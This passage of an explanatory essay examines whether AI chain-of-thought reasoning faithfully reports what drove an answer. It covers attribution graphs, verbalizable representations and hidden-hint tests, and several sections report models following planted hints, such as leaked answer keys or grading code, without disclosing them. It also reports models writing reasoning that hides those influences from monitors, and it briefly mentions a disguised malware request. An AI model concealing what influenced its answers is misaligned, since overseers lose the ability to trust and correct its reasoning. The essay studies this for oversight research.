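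On its own, the replacement only roughly copies the original model. For a small research model with 18 layers, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding the easiest ones. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the two. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, taking as given which earlier tokens the model draws on. The corrected replacement then matches the original's output exactly on that prompt.

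They use this to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Its arrows show how strongly each node contributes to later ones. The arrows into a feature add up exactly to the input that determines its activity, so the graph is in one sense complete at every step.

For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the research model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote their first letters, which feed into features that promote "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for one of the words, the features for its first letter weakened too, as expected from the graph.

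Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. They estimate how much each node influences the output through all paths, and keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80% of the total. After they prune the arrows too, typically a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 arrows remain. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds are arbitrary and that they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph readable. The following table shows how the graph of another acronym changes with the threshold. The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

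| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A rule that keeps only the top 80% would drop Martin's name, just as the five-point minimum would. Ignoring signs, the name accounts for 3 of the 73 points that the features contribute in the first row of the earlier table.

The pruned graphs are still hard to read, since they often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. So the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the parts they find most interesting. They deliberately leave out features that are necessary but "boring", such as the ones that detect that an addition problem is maths. This is causal selection again, like leaving oxygen out of an explanation of a forest fire.

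### What the graphs leave unexplained

The error terms make the sums come out right without explaining anything. They have arrows going out but none coming in, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one case, someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

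Holding attention fixed leaves another gap. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, it answered "B". The graph showed that a feature marking the correct option led to "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. The verdict on Martin is also a choice between listed options, so its graph might have the same gap. Graphs also show only active features by default, so they can omit a feature whose suppression by another feature helped produce the answer. The suppressed feature's inactivity resembles Mill's negative conditions, such as the lack of grit on the road.

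Finally, the replacement network may reach the same output as the original by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by switching off features one at a time on 20 prompts and comparing the effects on later features with the influence the graphs showed. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. But when they made the same change in both networks and followed it through many layers, the results diverged widely. The graphs therefore seem fairly reliable about which features influence which, but much less reliable about the exact size of those influences over long chains of features.

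In the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work.

### Which representations a model can put into words

An outsider with access to the network produces these graphs, but a model explaining itself can draw only on what its own processing makes available for speech. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, investigates how much is available. The researchers calculated how a small change to the model's activations partway through the network would affect its tendency to produce each word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged this over a thousand prompts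 to find the internal directions that generally dispose the model to say a given word. Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and the study calls the space of such combinations the J-space.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but it seems to control what the model reports. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The direction for "Soccer" was active just before the model answered "Soccer", and when they swapped it for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside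 part.

The J-space also carries some steps that the model never writes down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the J-space before it answered. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" there, the answer changed to "6".

Other influences bypass the J-space. In one test, a model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters have been used. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the directions that represent numbers made no difference. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. Information can therefore affect what a model writes without being in a form the model can report, and a direct question can put the same information into that form.

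Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, compares this with the human brain, which adjusts our posture without our noticing but lets us describe a plan to go shopping. The 10% figure measures variation in activations, and nobody has shown that influences divide up in the same proportion, so it doesn't show that a model can verbalize only 10% of its influences. The technique also misses many concepts that take more than one token to express. A model that is ready to say "spider" may still be unable to verbalize that concept's influence on its answer.

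### Turning the numbers into sentences

We could put the first row of Martin's table into words: "Compared with a description that said 'presented', had no thank-you slide and used the original name, the slide lowered the chance of 'yes' by 50 points, the phrase raised it by 20 and the name raised it by 3." This short sentence covers every feature on the chosen list. So a complete account in ordinary language is possible once someone has chosen the features, the baseline and the method of dividing the credit.

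This method takes a lot of work because someone has to estimate the rate of "yes" for all eight combinations of the three features, and 20 features would have over a million combinations. A model writing its chain of thought has not done any of these runs. It might estimate some of the effects in another way, but the line-width experiment suggests that it may not have the relevant information in a form it can report unless someone asks for it.

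Error terms make completeness easier to achieve. An explanation could name a few factors and attribute the remaining 30% of the difference to unidentified influences. Even a very poor explanation can be made complete this way, so completeness alone is no sign of quality. But if somebody had measured the remainder, the reader could see how much the named factors fail to explain.

The sentence about Martin is also less informative than it looks. It leaves out that "passed off" matters three times as much when the slide is there, and slightly different figures would have given his name a score of zero. A manager worried about the name would do better to change only the name, rerun the model many times, and see whether the verdicts change.

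## The hidden-hint test: mention whatever flips the answer

Changing one thing and watching the verdict is also the basis of the best-known test of chain-of-thought faithfulness. The tester doesn't try to find everything that influenced an answer, but plants a single influence and checks whether the model verbalizes it. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say (C).
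2. Ask the question again with a hint towards another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A).
3. Keep the case only if the answer moves to (A).
4. Read the chain of thought and check whether it says that the hint affected the answer.

The disclosure rate is the share of the kept cases that pass the last step. An answer flip is a change of answer caused by an intervention, and the test's rule is that an explanation must mention whatever caused the flip.

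### From biased prompts to planted hints

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, the prompt included worked examples with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

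Turpin and colleagues also used questions about social stereotypes. Each question described two people and left open which of them had done something wrong. The researchers added a weak piece of evidence against each person, then swapped the evidence between them. A model that relied on the evidence should change its answer after the swap. The models often chose the stereotyped person both times and cited whichever piece of evidence supported that choice.

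In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They used six hints. In the mildest, the user says "I think the answer is (X)". In another, the conversation shows that the model already gave the hinted answer. A third puts a black square beside the right option in ten examples and beside the hinted option in the real question. The other three put the hinted answer in the question's metadata, in leaked grading code, or in a message saying that the model has gained unauthorized access to the system. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the hints' wording.

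When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both did so more often than the non-reasoning models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space.

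Some answers would have changed without any hint, and Chen and colleagues corrected for this. Suppose a question has four options. With the hint, 30% of answers move to the hinted option and 8% move to one of the two options that are neither the hinted one nor the original answer. The hint gives no reason to choose those two, so the 8% is presumably chance. If chance moves spread evenly over the options, about 4 of the 30 points are also chance, and the hint accounts for 26. If the chains mention the hint in 9 of the 30, the disclosure rate rises from 9/30, or 30%, to 9/26, or 35%. In general, with n options, a share p of answers moving to the hinted option and a share q moving elsewhere, the correction divides the raw rate by

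1 − q / ((n − 2) × p).

The assumption of even spreading fails when the hinted option is correct, because a model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second attempt. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on* reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked questions it had got wrong again, without any hint, it answered correctly about 15% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.1 the figure was about 31%. The test would count such a recovery as a flip and penalise the chain of thought for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

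### Results for newer models

Developers' own reports no longer give a figure directly comparable with Chen's. In 2025, several of Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, described hint tests as uninformative because newer models rarely used the hints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the best the company has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

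OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related test. The researchers change a task, for example by adding a hint, and a second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether the change influenced the answer. The score combines how often this monitor catches real influences with how often it correctly reports that there was none, so a monitor that always reports an influence scores badly. Averaged over this and other kinds of test, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote shorter chains and sometimes almost none. On a set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, it scored lower even when its chains were long. The change shifted its answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. However, Astra's final answers to these questions cited the change more often than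 Sol's did.

Independent researchers at Redwood Research repeated Chen's test more directly in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on*. A human designed most of the experiments, and an automated research tool ran them. All thirty models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, sometimes followed incorrect hints. Newer Claude models did so less than older ones, but Sonnet 4.5 still followed the black square on 24% of the eligible questions, so Anthropic seems to have dismissed the test too early. The GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. However, researchers can see only a summary of these models' reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentions.

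All thirty models disclosed incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 points. The gap shrank to 19 points after the researchers dropped questions that the models sometimes got right unaided. One possible reason for the remaining gap is that once a hint has pointed to a correct answer, a model can find a good argument for it, and its written reasoning then seems complete without the hint.

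Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions and found 10,276 flips. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used made little difference. The rates also depended on the hint and on the method used to judge the reasoning. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method counted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "professor believes", as disclosure and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

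| Hint towards the wrong answer | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It is in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

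When the hint is a professor's opinion, the two methods' disclosure rates differ by 43 points on the same chains of thought. A chain can mention the professor but argue for the answer on other grounds, and only one method counts that as disclosure. Young did not check either method against human labels. The choice of judge may also explain part of the disagreement over DeepSeek-R1, which disclosed 74.8% of hints in Young's study and 39% in Chen's. In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, Claude Opus 4.8 rated R1 far more faithful than Chen had reported, but the much older Claude 3 Opus rated the same transcripts close to Chen's figure. Young's hints were also more explicit, which may have contributed to the disagreement.

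The test's result also depends on whether the tester reads the chain of thought or only the final response. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the hints that flipped an answer were acknowledged in the chain of thought, but only about 28.6% in the final response. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who reads only the final response may therefore never learn of a hint that is discussed in the reasoning.

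### One influence, chosen by the tester

The hidden-hint test avoids the problem of endless influences because the tester has already picked one to check. Suppose the model says Martin did not wrongly take credit, and a tester adds "The head of HR thinks he did", which flips the verdict. To pass, the chain of thought has to mention the head of HR, but it can leave out the thank-you slide, the phrase "passed off" and Martin's name.

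The flip has other causes besides the hint. Chen and colleagues found that models followed incorrect hints more often on harder questions, so the same hint might not have flipped the answer to an easier question. The tester attributes the flip to the hint because only the hint was varied. Someone who kept the hint and varied the question would attribute the flip to difficulty, just as biologists can attribute a fly's eye colour to genes or to temperature, depending on which they vary. Varying the hint makes sense for oversight, since an overseer wants to know whether a model used a stolen answer key.

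A high disclosure rate is evidence only about the hints tested and perhaps similar ones. *Inference-Time-Compute*, a research note on two early reasoning models, found that disclosure rates varied widely between hints, even for the same model. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview disclosed a professor's opinion in 52% of flips and a black square in 17%. When the user objected "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", it almost never gave the objection as its reason for changing its answer. The researchers also told several non-reasoning models to include "all relevant factors" in their reasoning, but this did not significantly raise their disclosure rates. A model that discloses a professor's opinion may therefore still omit the influence of Martin's name, and a general instruction to be complete may not help.

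A model could also score well by mentioning every hint it sees, whether or not the hint affected its answer. *Inference-Time-Compute* checked for this by including cases in which the model mentioned a hint that had not changed its answer. The reasoning models still did better than the others.

### Thirty small influences and no flip

The rule runs into trouble when an answer depends on many small influences. In another invented version of the case, the description contains thirty details that each make Martin look slightly worse, such as an email he answered late. We can measure their effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". This is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when "yes" is more likely. Suppose each detail adds 0.1 and everything in Martin's favour subtracts a fixed 2.05. The total is 30 × 0.1 − 2.05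 = 0.95. Suppose for now that the model always gives the more probable answer.

| Details removed | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 72.1% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.85 | 70.1% | Yes |
| 9 | 0.05 | 51.2% | Yes |
| 10 | −0.05 | 48.8% | No |
| 30 | −2.05 | 11.4% | No |

Removing any one detail leaves the verdict at "yes". If the rule covers only single influences, the model doesn't have to mention any of the thirty, although together they raised the probability of "yes" from 11% to 72%. Extending the rule to groups would cover them, because removing any ten details flips the verdict. But there are about 30 million such groups, and the rule gives no reason to mention one over another. One sentence could still describe the situation accurately: "Thirty minor details counted against Martin, and any twenty-one of them would have been enough."

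Whether the rule covers a detail also depends on what else is in the description. With only twenty of the details, the verdict is "no", and adding a twenty-first flips it to "yes". The model would then have to mention that detail, even though it adds the same 0.1 as it does among the thirty. Whether an influence flips the answer therefore depends on how close the model already was to changing its answer, as well as on how strong the influence is.

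The rule can also miss strong influences. Suppose the description has only two incriminating facts: Martin told the board that he built the forecast alone, and he deleted Asha's name from the file. Each adds 3 to the log-odds, and the same 2.05 is subtracted. The total is 3.95 with both facts, 0.95 with either one alone, and −2.05 with neither. Removing just one fact leaves the verdict at "yes", so the rule doesn't require the model to mention either, although together they are the whole case against him. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that an outcome has two or more causes, each of which would have been enough alone.

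The hidden-hint test leaves out one common form of overdetermination. If the professor in the hint favours the answer the model would have given anyway, the answer doesn't change and the tester discards the case. In such cases, the model may have relied on the professor, on its own knowledge or on both.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that handles both problems. They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given factor. If the smallest such number is k, the factor's degree of responsibility is

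1 / (k + 1).

A factor that isn't a cause has a degree of zero. The main example is an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five others had voted the other way, the candidate would have won 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six voters for the winner has a degree of 1.

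Removing one of the thirty details about Martin flips the verdict only after we have removed nine others, which leaves twenty-one details and log-odds of 0.05. So k is 9, and each detail has a degree of responsibility of 1/10. Each of the two incriminating facts has a degree of 1/2, because the verdict depends on one once we remove the other. A hint that flips the answer by itself has a degree of 1. The measure therefore agrees with the hidden-hint test where the test works, and also detects influences that the test misses.

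Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the underlying definition of a cause with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. Under that test, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each detail about Martin passes, since any twenty-one of them are sufficient and any twenty are not. But the test gives only a yes or a no, so it doesn't distinguish a decisive hint from one of thirty minor details.

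Degree of responsibility gives each factor a number, but we still have to choose how high that number must be before the model has to mention the factor. If the minimum is 1/5, the model has to mention the two incriminating facts but not the thirty details, so it can again leave out everything that led to the verdict. If the minimum is 1/10, it has to mention all thirty details too.

The number also depends on how we divide up the influences, which is the same problem we saw with Lewis's bald tire. If the thirty details fill three paragraphs, ten in each, and we treat each paragraph as one influence, then removing any paragraph flips the verdict. Each paragraph therefore has a degree of 1, while each detail in it has a degree of 1/10.

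A more technical problem is that the measure counts how many factors we change but ignores how far we change them. Suppose the description also gives the percentage of the forecast that Asha built, and a larger share makes "yes" more likely. We could lower the share until the log-odds were barely above zero. The verdict would then depend on every remaining detail that favours "yes", including a comma that raises the probability by a hundredth of a point. Because we changed only one other factor, the comma and each of the thirty details would have a degree of at least 1/2. Chockler and Halpern mention a refined definition of causation that permits only "allowable" changes, which could rule this out, but someone would have to decide which percentages are allowable.

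The measure also doesn't reliably reflect how strong an influence is. If one of the two incriminating facts added 6 to the log-odds instead of 3, each would still be enough on its own, and each would still have a degree of 1/2.

Finally, the calculation requires knowing how every combination of factors would affect the outcome. For an election, we can work this out from the votes and the counting rule. For a language model we would have to test the combinations, and thirty details have over a billion. Even that might not be enough when one influence pre-empts another, as Suzy's rock pre-empted Billy's. Her degree of responsibility for the broken bottle is 1/2 and his is zero, but to get this result Chockler and Halpern have to include in their model which rock hit the bottle. Similarly, if a prompt contains both a leaked answer key and a professor's opinion, the model might use the key without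 using the opinion. A tester who sees only the answers can't distinguish this from a case in which both contributed.

### What a flip means when answers are random

So far the model has always given the more probable answer, but in practice its answer can vary from run to run. The probability of "yes" is 72.1% with all thirty details and 70.1% with one removed. If a tester runs each version once, there is a 21.6% chance of getting "yes" with the detail and "no" without it. But running the full description twice gives a 20.1% chance of "yes" the first time and "no" the second, so nearly all the apparent flips would be due to chance.

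Hints usually switch many more answers than randomness or minor changes to the prompt do. In *Inference-Time-Compute*, hints switched about 10–30% of answers, while randomness and minor prompt changes switched about 1–5%. But where hints switched only 10% and the other causes switched 5%, those causes could account for as many as half of the switches attributed to hints.

A correction like Chen's helps with the average but not with individual cases. In the earlier example, it attributes 26 of every 30 flips to the hint but doesn't identify which 26. If a chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the tester can't be sure the hint affected that answer.

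One way around this is to remove the randomness. Young did this by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. This doesn't always work. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on* found that DeepSeek-R1's answers still varied a lot at temperature zero on the service used, and Claude models don't accept that setting when they reason at length. The results would also apply to a version of the model that most people don't use.

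Another way is to use the same randomness in both runs. Suppose the model draws a number between 0 and 100 and answers "yes" if it is below the probability of "yes". If both runs use the same draw, removing one of the thirty details flips the verdict only when the number falls between 70.1 and 72.1, which happens 2% of the time. With separate draws, the verdict flipped 21.6% of the time. The probabilities are the same either way, so whether a detail "flipped" the verdict in a given run depends partly on how we treat the randomness. This is harder still for a real chain of thought, because once the two texts diverge, the same random numbers apply to different choices of words.

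A tester could also run each version hundreds of times and count a flip only when the majority verdict changes. This removes most of the noise, but a tiny influence can still change the verdict. Adding the twenty-first detail counts as a flip because it moves the probability of "yes" from 48.8% to 51.2%, while a hint that moved it from 52% to 95% would not count.

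## The reply that an omitted hint may show only incompleteness

In a December 2025 paper, since revised, Zaman and Srivastava say they think the hidden-hint test confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. They point out that a language model spreads its computation over many parts of the network at once, while a chain of thought is a single line of sentences, so turning one into the other always loses something. A chain that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete but still describe some of the model's reasoning accurately, whereas an unfaithful chain doesn't match the reasoning at all.

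The distinction is fair. A police report that mentions the icy road but not the drunk driver contains nothing false. But the need to leave things out doesn't explain why a model would leave out the hint in particular. "The professor's opinion influenced me" is only five words, and in these cases the answer would have been different without that opinion. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives an example where lack of space hardly explains the omission. Telling three small models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made them pick it 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models in the study cited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases.

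The general argument shows that some omissions could be mere incompleteness, and we need experiments to find out whether the omitted hints are among them. Zaman and Srivastava ran three kinds of test, mainly on three small models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and gemma-3-4b) and three sets of multi-step questions. Their hints were the professor's opinion, the metadata and the black squares. They first repeated the usual test and found that the chains did not disclose the hint in about 80% or more of flips, and in nearly all flips for the metadata and the black squares.

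### Did the silent reasoning do any work?

Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other faithfulness metrics to the chains that had failed. The first, Filler Tokens, replaces the whole chain with three dots and leaves the hint in the prompt. If the answer changes, the chain counts as faithful, because the model needed the text to reach its answer. The second, FUR, retrains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. If forgetting even one step changes the answer the model gives without a chain of thought, the chain counts as faithful.

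The table gives the Filler Tokens results for one set of science questions, OpenbookQA. It leaves out Llama-3-8B, which mostly wrote empty or broken chains when given a hint.

| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 34 of 233 (15%) | 39 of 484 (8%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 of 54 (30%) | 13 of 36 (36%) | 21 of 39 (54%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15 of 120 (13%) | 1 of 471 (0.2%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
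| Qwen-3-32B | 31 of 55 (56%) | 36 of 146 (25%) | 47 of 65 (72%) |

FUR gave higher figures for Llama-3.2-3B, between 57% and 97% depending on the questions and the hint, but mostly lower ones for gemma. FUR is lenient because a long chain is more likely to contain at least one step that matters.

These results show that much of the silent reasoning affected the answer, but not that a reader could learn from it what had affected the answer. If a model reaches the professor's option through a series of bad arguments, replacing those arguments with dots may well change its answer, and the chain will pass. In Barez and colleagues' terms, both metrics test whether the reasoning is causally relevant, while the hint test checks whether it is complete, and a chain can easily have one property without the other.

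The low figures are a bigger problem for the reply. When Llama-3.3-70B took its answer from the metadata without saying so, removing its written reasoning left the answer unchanged in 470 of 471 cases. In those 470 cases, the text neither mentioned the hint nor affected the answer, so it is hard to see the text as an incomplete account of the reasoning behind it.

### Sixteen chances to mention the hint

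The second test gives the model more chances. If a chain omits the hint only because it can't include everything, another attempt at the same question might include it. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 chains for each question with the hint present. Let n be the number that ended in the hinted answer, and c the number of those that disclosed the hint. If we pick k of the n chains at random, the probability that at least one of them discloses the hint is

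1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average over all questions is called faithful@k.

With the professor hint, gemma's score reached almost 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. At k = 32, gemma and Llama-3.3-70B were both above 80% on every set of questions they answered. With the metadata and black squares hints, extra attempts made little difference for most models. The exceptions were Qwen-3-32B, which improved steadily with both, and Llama-3.2-3B on one set of questions.

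A high faithful@16 score is compatible with a low disclosure rate. Suppose 40 chains end in the hinted answer and four of them disclose the hint. The disclosure rate is 10%, but faithful@16 is 88%. The high score may reflect only the few runs in which the model happened to disclose the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava accept that faithful@k can't settle this worry for any single question, but they think the overall pattern counts against it for three reasons. The score rises steadily with k, which they say doesn't fit random disclosure. It also rises sharply for the professor hint and barely at all for the others, whereas random disclosure should produce similar growth for all. And their third test, on mediation, suggests that the hint shapes the reasoning even when the chain doesn't mention it.

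The first two reasons don't seem to work. Under the formula, the score never falls as k grows, and it rises whenever some chains disclose the hint and enough others don't. The contrast between hints could come from their disclosure rates alone. If each run independently has a 10% chance of disclosing the hint, the chance of at least one disclosure in sixteen runs is 81%. If each run has a 0.2% chance, the chance over sixteen runs is only 3%, so the curve looks flat on a graph.

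Zaman and Srivastava also attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but in their experiment they sampled more chains rather than longer ones. They did this because models often stop early even when they have room, and forcing them to continue can make them behave unnaturally. Still, Chen and colleagues had found that chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so lack of room is probably not the main cause.

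Resampling can still help an overseer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should account for variation in a model's output instead of treating one run as definitive. Martin's manager could ask the model the same question sixteen times and read every chain. If the head of HR's opinion had swayed the verdict, one of the chains might reveal it. But Martin's own verdict came with one chain, and a disclosure in another run doesn't make that chain any more informative.

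### A judge that missed most disclosures

All these figures depend on an automatic judge, the model gpt-oss-20b, which classified each chain by whether it disclosed the hint's influence on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava checked its labels against their own reading of 100 chains. The labels matched their reading 80% of the time, but the judge's precision was 36% and its recall 31%. These percentages imply that 16 of the 100 chains disclosed the hint's influence, and that the judge found five of those and wrongly flagged nine others. Labelling every chain "not disclosed" would have been right 84% of the time.

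For the comparison with other metrics, the missed disclosures matter most, because some of the chains that were counted as silent and passed Filler Tokens or FUR may have disclosed the hint. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated both tests using only chains that contained no words from the hint. The percentages fell slightly in a few settings, but the overall pattern stayed the same, which is a good answer to that problem.

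It doesn't cover faithful@k, where the false alarms matter more. The judge wrongly flagged nine of the 84 silent chains (11%) as disclosing the hint. If it made such errors at random, a model that never disclosed the hint would still score about 84% at k = 16. The errors probably aren't all random, because the curves for the metadata and black squares didn't rise. But a weak judge could easily mistake a mention of the professor for disclosure, so the rise for the professor hint may be partly an artefact.

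### Direct and indirect effects

The third test is whether a hint changes the answer directly, regardless of the model's written reasoning, or indirectly, by changing that reasoning. Causal mediation analysis separates the two effects by pairing prompts with chains of thought generated from different prompts.

Suppose we ask a model about Martin using two descriptions, one with the sentence "The head of HR thinks he did" and one without it, and save one chain of thought from each. Neither chain mentions the head of HR. We then give the model each description with each chain and record the probability that it answers "yes". The figures are invented.

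| | Chain written without the hint | Chain written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Description without the hint | 20% | 60% |
| Description with the hint | 35% | 80% |

The natural direct effect is the change when we add the hint to the description but keep the original chain, here 35 − 20 = 15 points. The natural indirect effect is the change when we leave the hint out but swap in the chain it produced, here 60 − 20 = 40 points. The total effect is 60 points, 5 more than the sum of these two, because in this example the hint has a slightly larger effect when the chain already supports it.

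Using only chains that didn't disclose the hint, Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. This effect was larger than the direct effect on some questions and smaller on others. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, while the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares. But when Qwen-3-32B saw the metadata hint, the chains it wrote made the hinted answer less likely.

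This is good evidence against the view that silent chains are always written to justify an answer the model has already chosen, but it may not apply to every model. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced the network's internal states at the positions of the reasoning text and compared the damage with that from similar replacements elsewhere. In some cases the reasoning looked plausible but had almost no influence of its own on the answer. Models trained specifically to reason tended to depend more on their reasoning text.

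The indirect effect is also of limited use to an overseer. In the example, the head of HR's opinion changed the reasoning and the reasoning changed the verdict, but the manager sees only the reasoning. Even a perfect reader couldn't find the 15 points of direct effect in the text, because they don't pass through it. The other 40 points appear there as arguments that look as if they came from the facts of the case.

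Zaman and Srivastava also looked for traces of the hint inside the network, using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate states into a ranking of possible next words. Words such as "professor" sometimes ranked near the top while the model was writing "however", starting a numbered step or stating its answer, even in chains that never used those words. This shows that the information was present, but not that the model used it. Eftekharizadeh's experiments illustrate how misleading such traces can be. In one model, changing the network's states along a direction that identified the expert's chosen option had a large effect on the explanation, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of that effect.

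### How small nudges add up

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on the copied-sentence experiments described earlier, examines the indirect effect in more detail. On 40 questions where a professor's opinion raised the rate of the hinted wrong answer by at least ten points, the copied sentences usually made that answer more likely gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the rise. The hint also seemed to make the model less likely to correct itself, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often.

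A simple calculation shows how much such nudges can change the verdict. Suppose a model makes eleven remarks about Martin, each either against him or in his favour, and gives the verdict that most of them support. If each remark is equally likely to go either way, the chance of "yes", the verdict against him, is 50%. If the head of HR's opinion raises the chance that each remark is against him to 60%, the chance of "yes" rises to 75%. Every remark could still be true, and most of them might have appeared without the hint.

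Nudging makes the omission easier to understand. The hint has only a small effect on each remark, so there may be no natural point to mention it, and the model may never compute the total effect. Zaman and Srivastava instead argue that the text compresses what the network did and omits the hint in doing so. If the nudging account is right, a longer text wouldn't necessarily help, because the model might have no estimate of the total effect to report.

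A name like Martin's can influence an answer through the same process. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, using the same résumés under names typical of Black or white men and women. They generated 500 chains for each résumé and name, grouped similar sentences, and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind of sentence. Remarks that the applicant was overqualified were among those that lowered the chance most. The names affected which remarks the model made, which helped explain the bias in its decisions, although models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason.

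### Valid reasoning that leaves out the hint

Zaman and Srivastava treat incompleteness as a defence, but Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, at the University of Glasgow, treat it as the problem. For *Correct but Incomplete*, a 2026 conference paper, they gave six open-weight models the correct answer disguised as a guess by the user. They collected 30 cases per model in which this changed a wrong answer to the right one, and the first author read all 180 chains. Depending on the model, 90–100% of the chains didn't acknowledge the guess. About half of the chains that didn't acknowledge it contained a logically valid argument for the answer, with a range of 36% to 59% across models.

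They worry that nobody could detect these omissions by reading, whereas an invalid argument is at least a warning sign. Like Anthropic, they compare a chain of thought to a student's working in an exam. An examiner can normally judge from a few solved problems how the student will do on others, but not if the student already had the answers.

As in the hint test, some of the flips may have had nothing to do with the guess, so some of these chains may omit less than they appear to. Richards and colleagues claim to show only that correct but incomplete chains exist, not how common they are in ordinary use. Their conclusion that chains of thought are "structurally post-hoc" goes further than their data and conflicts with the indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured.

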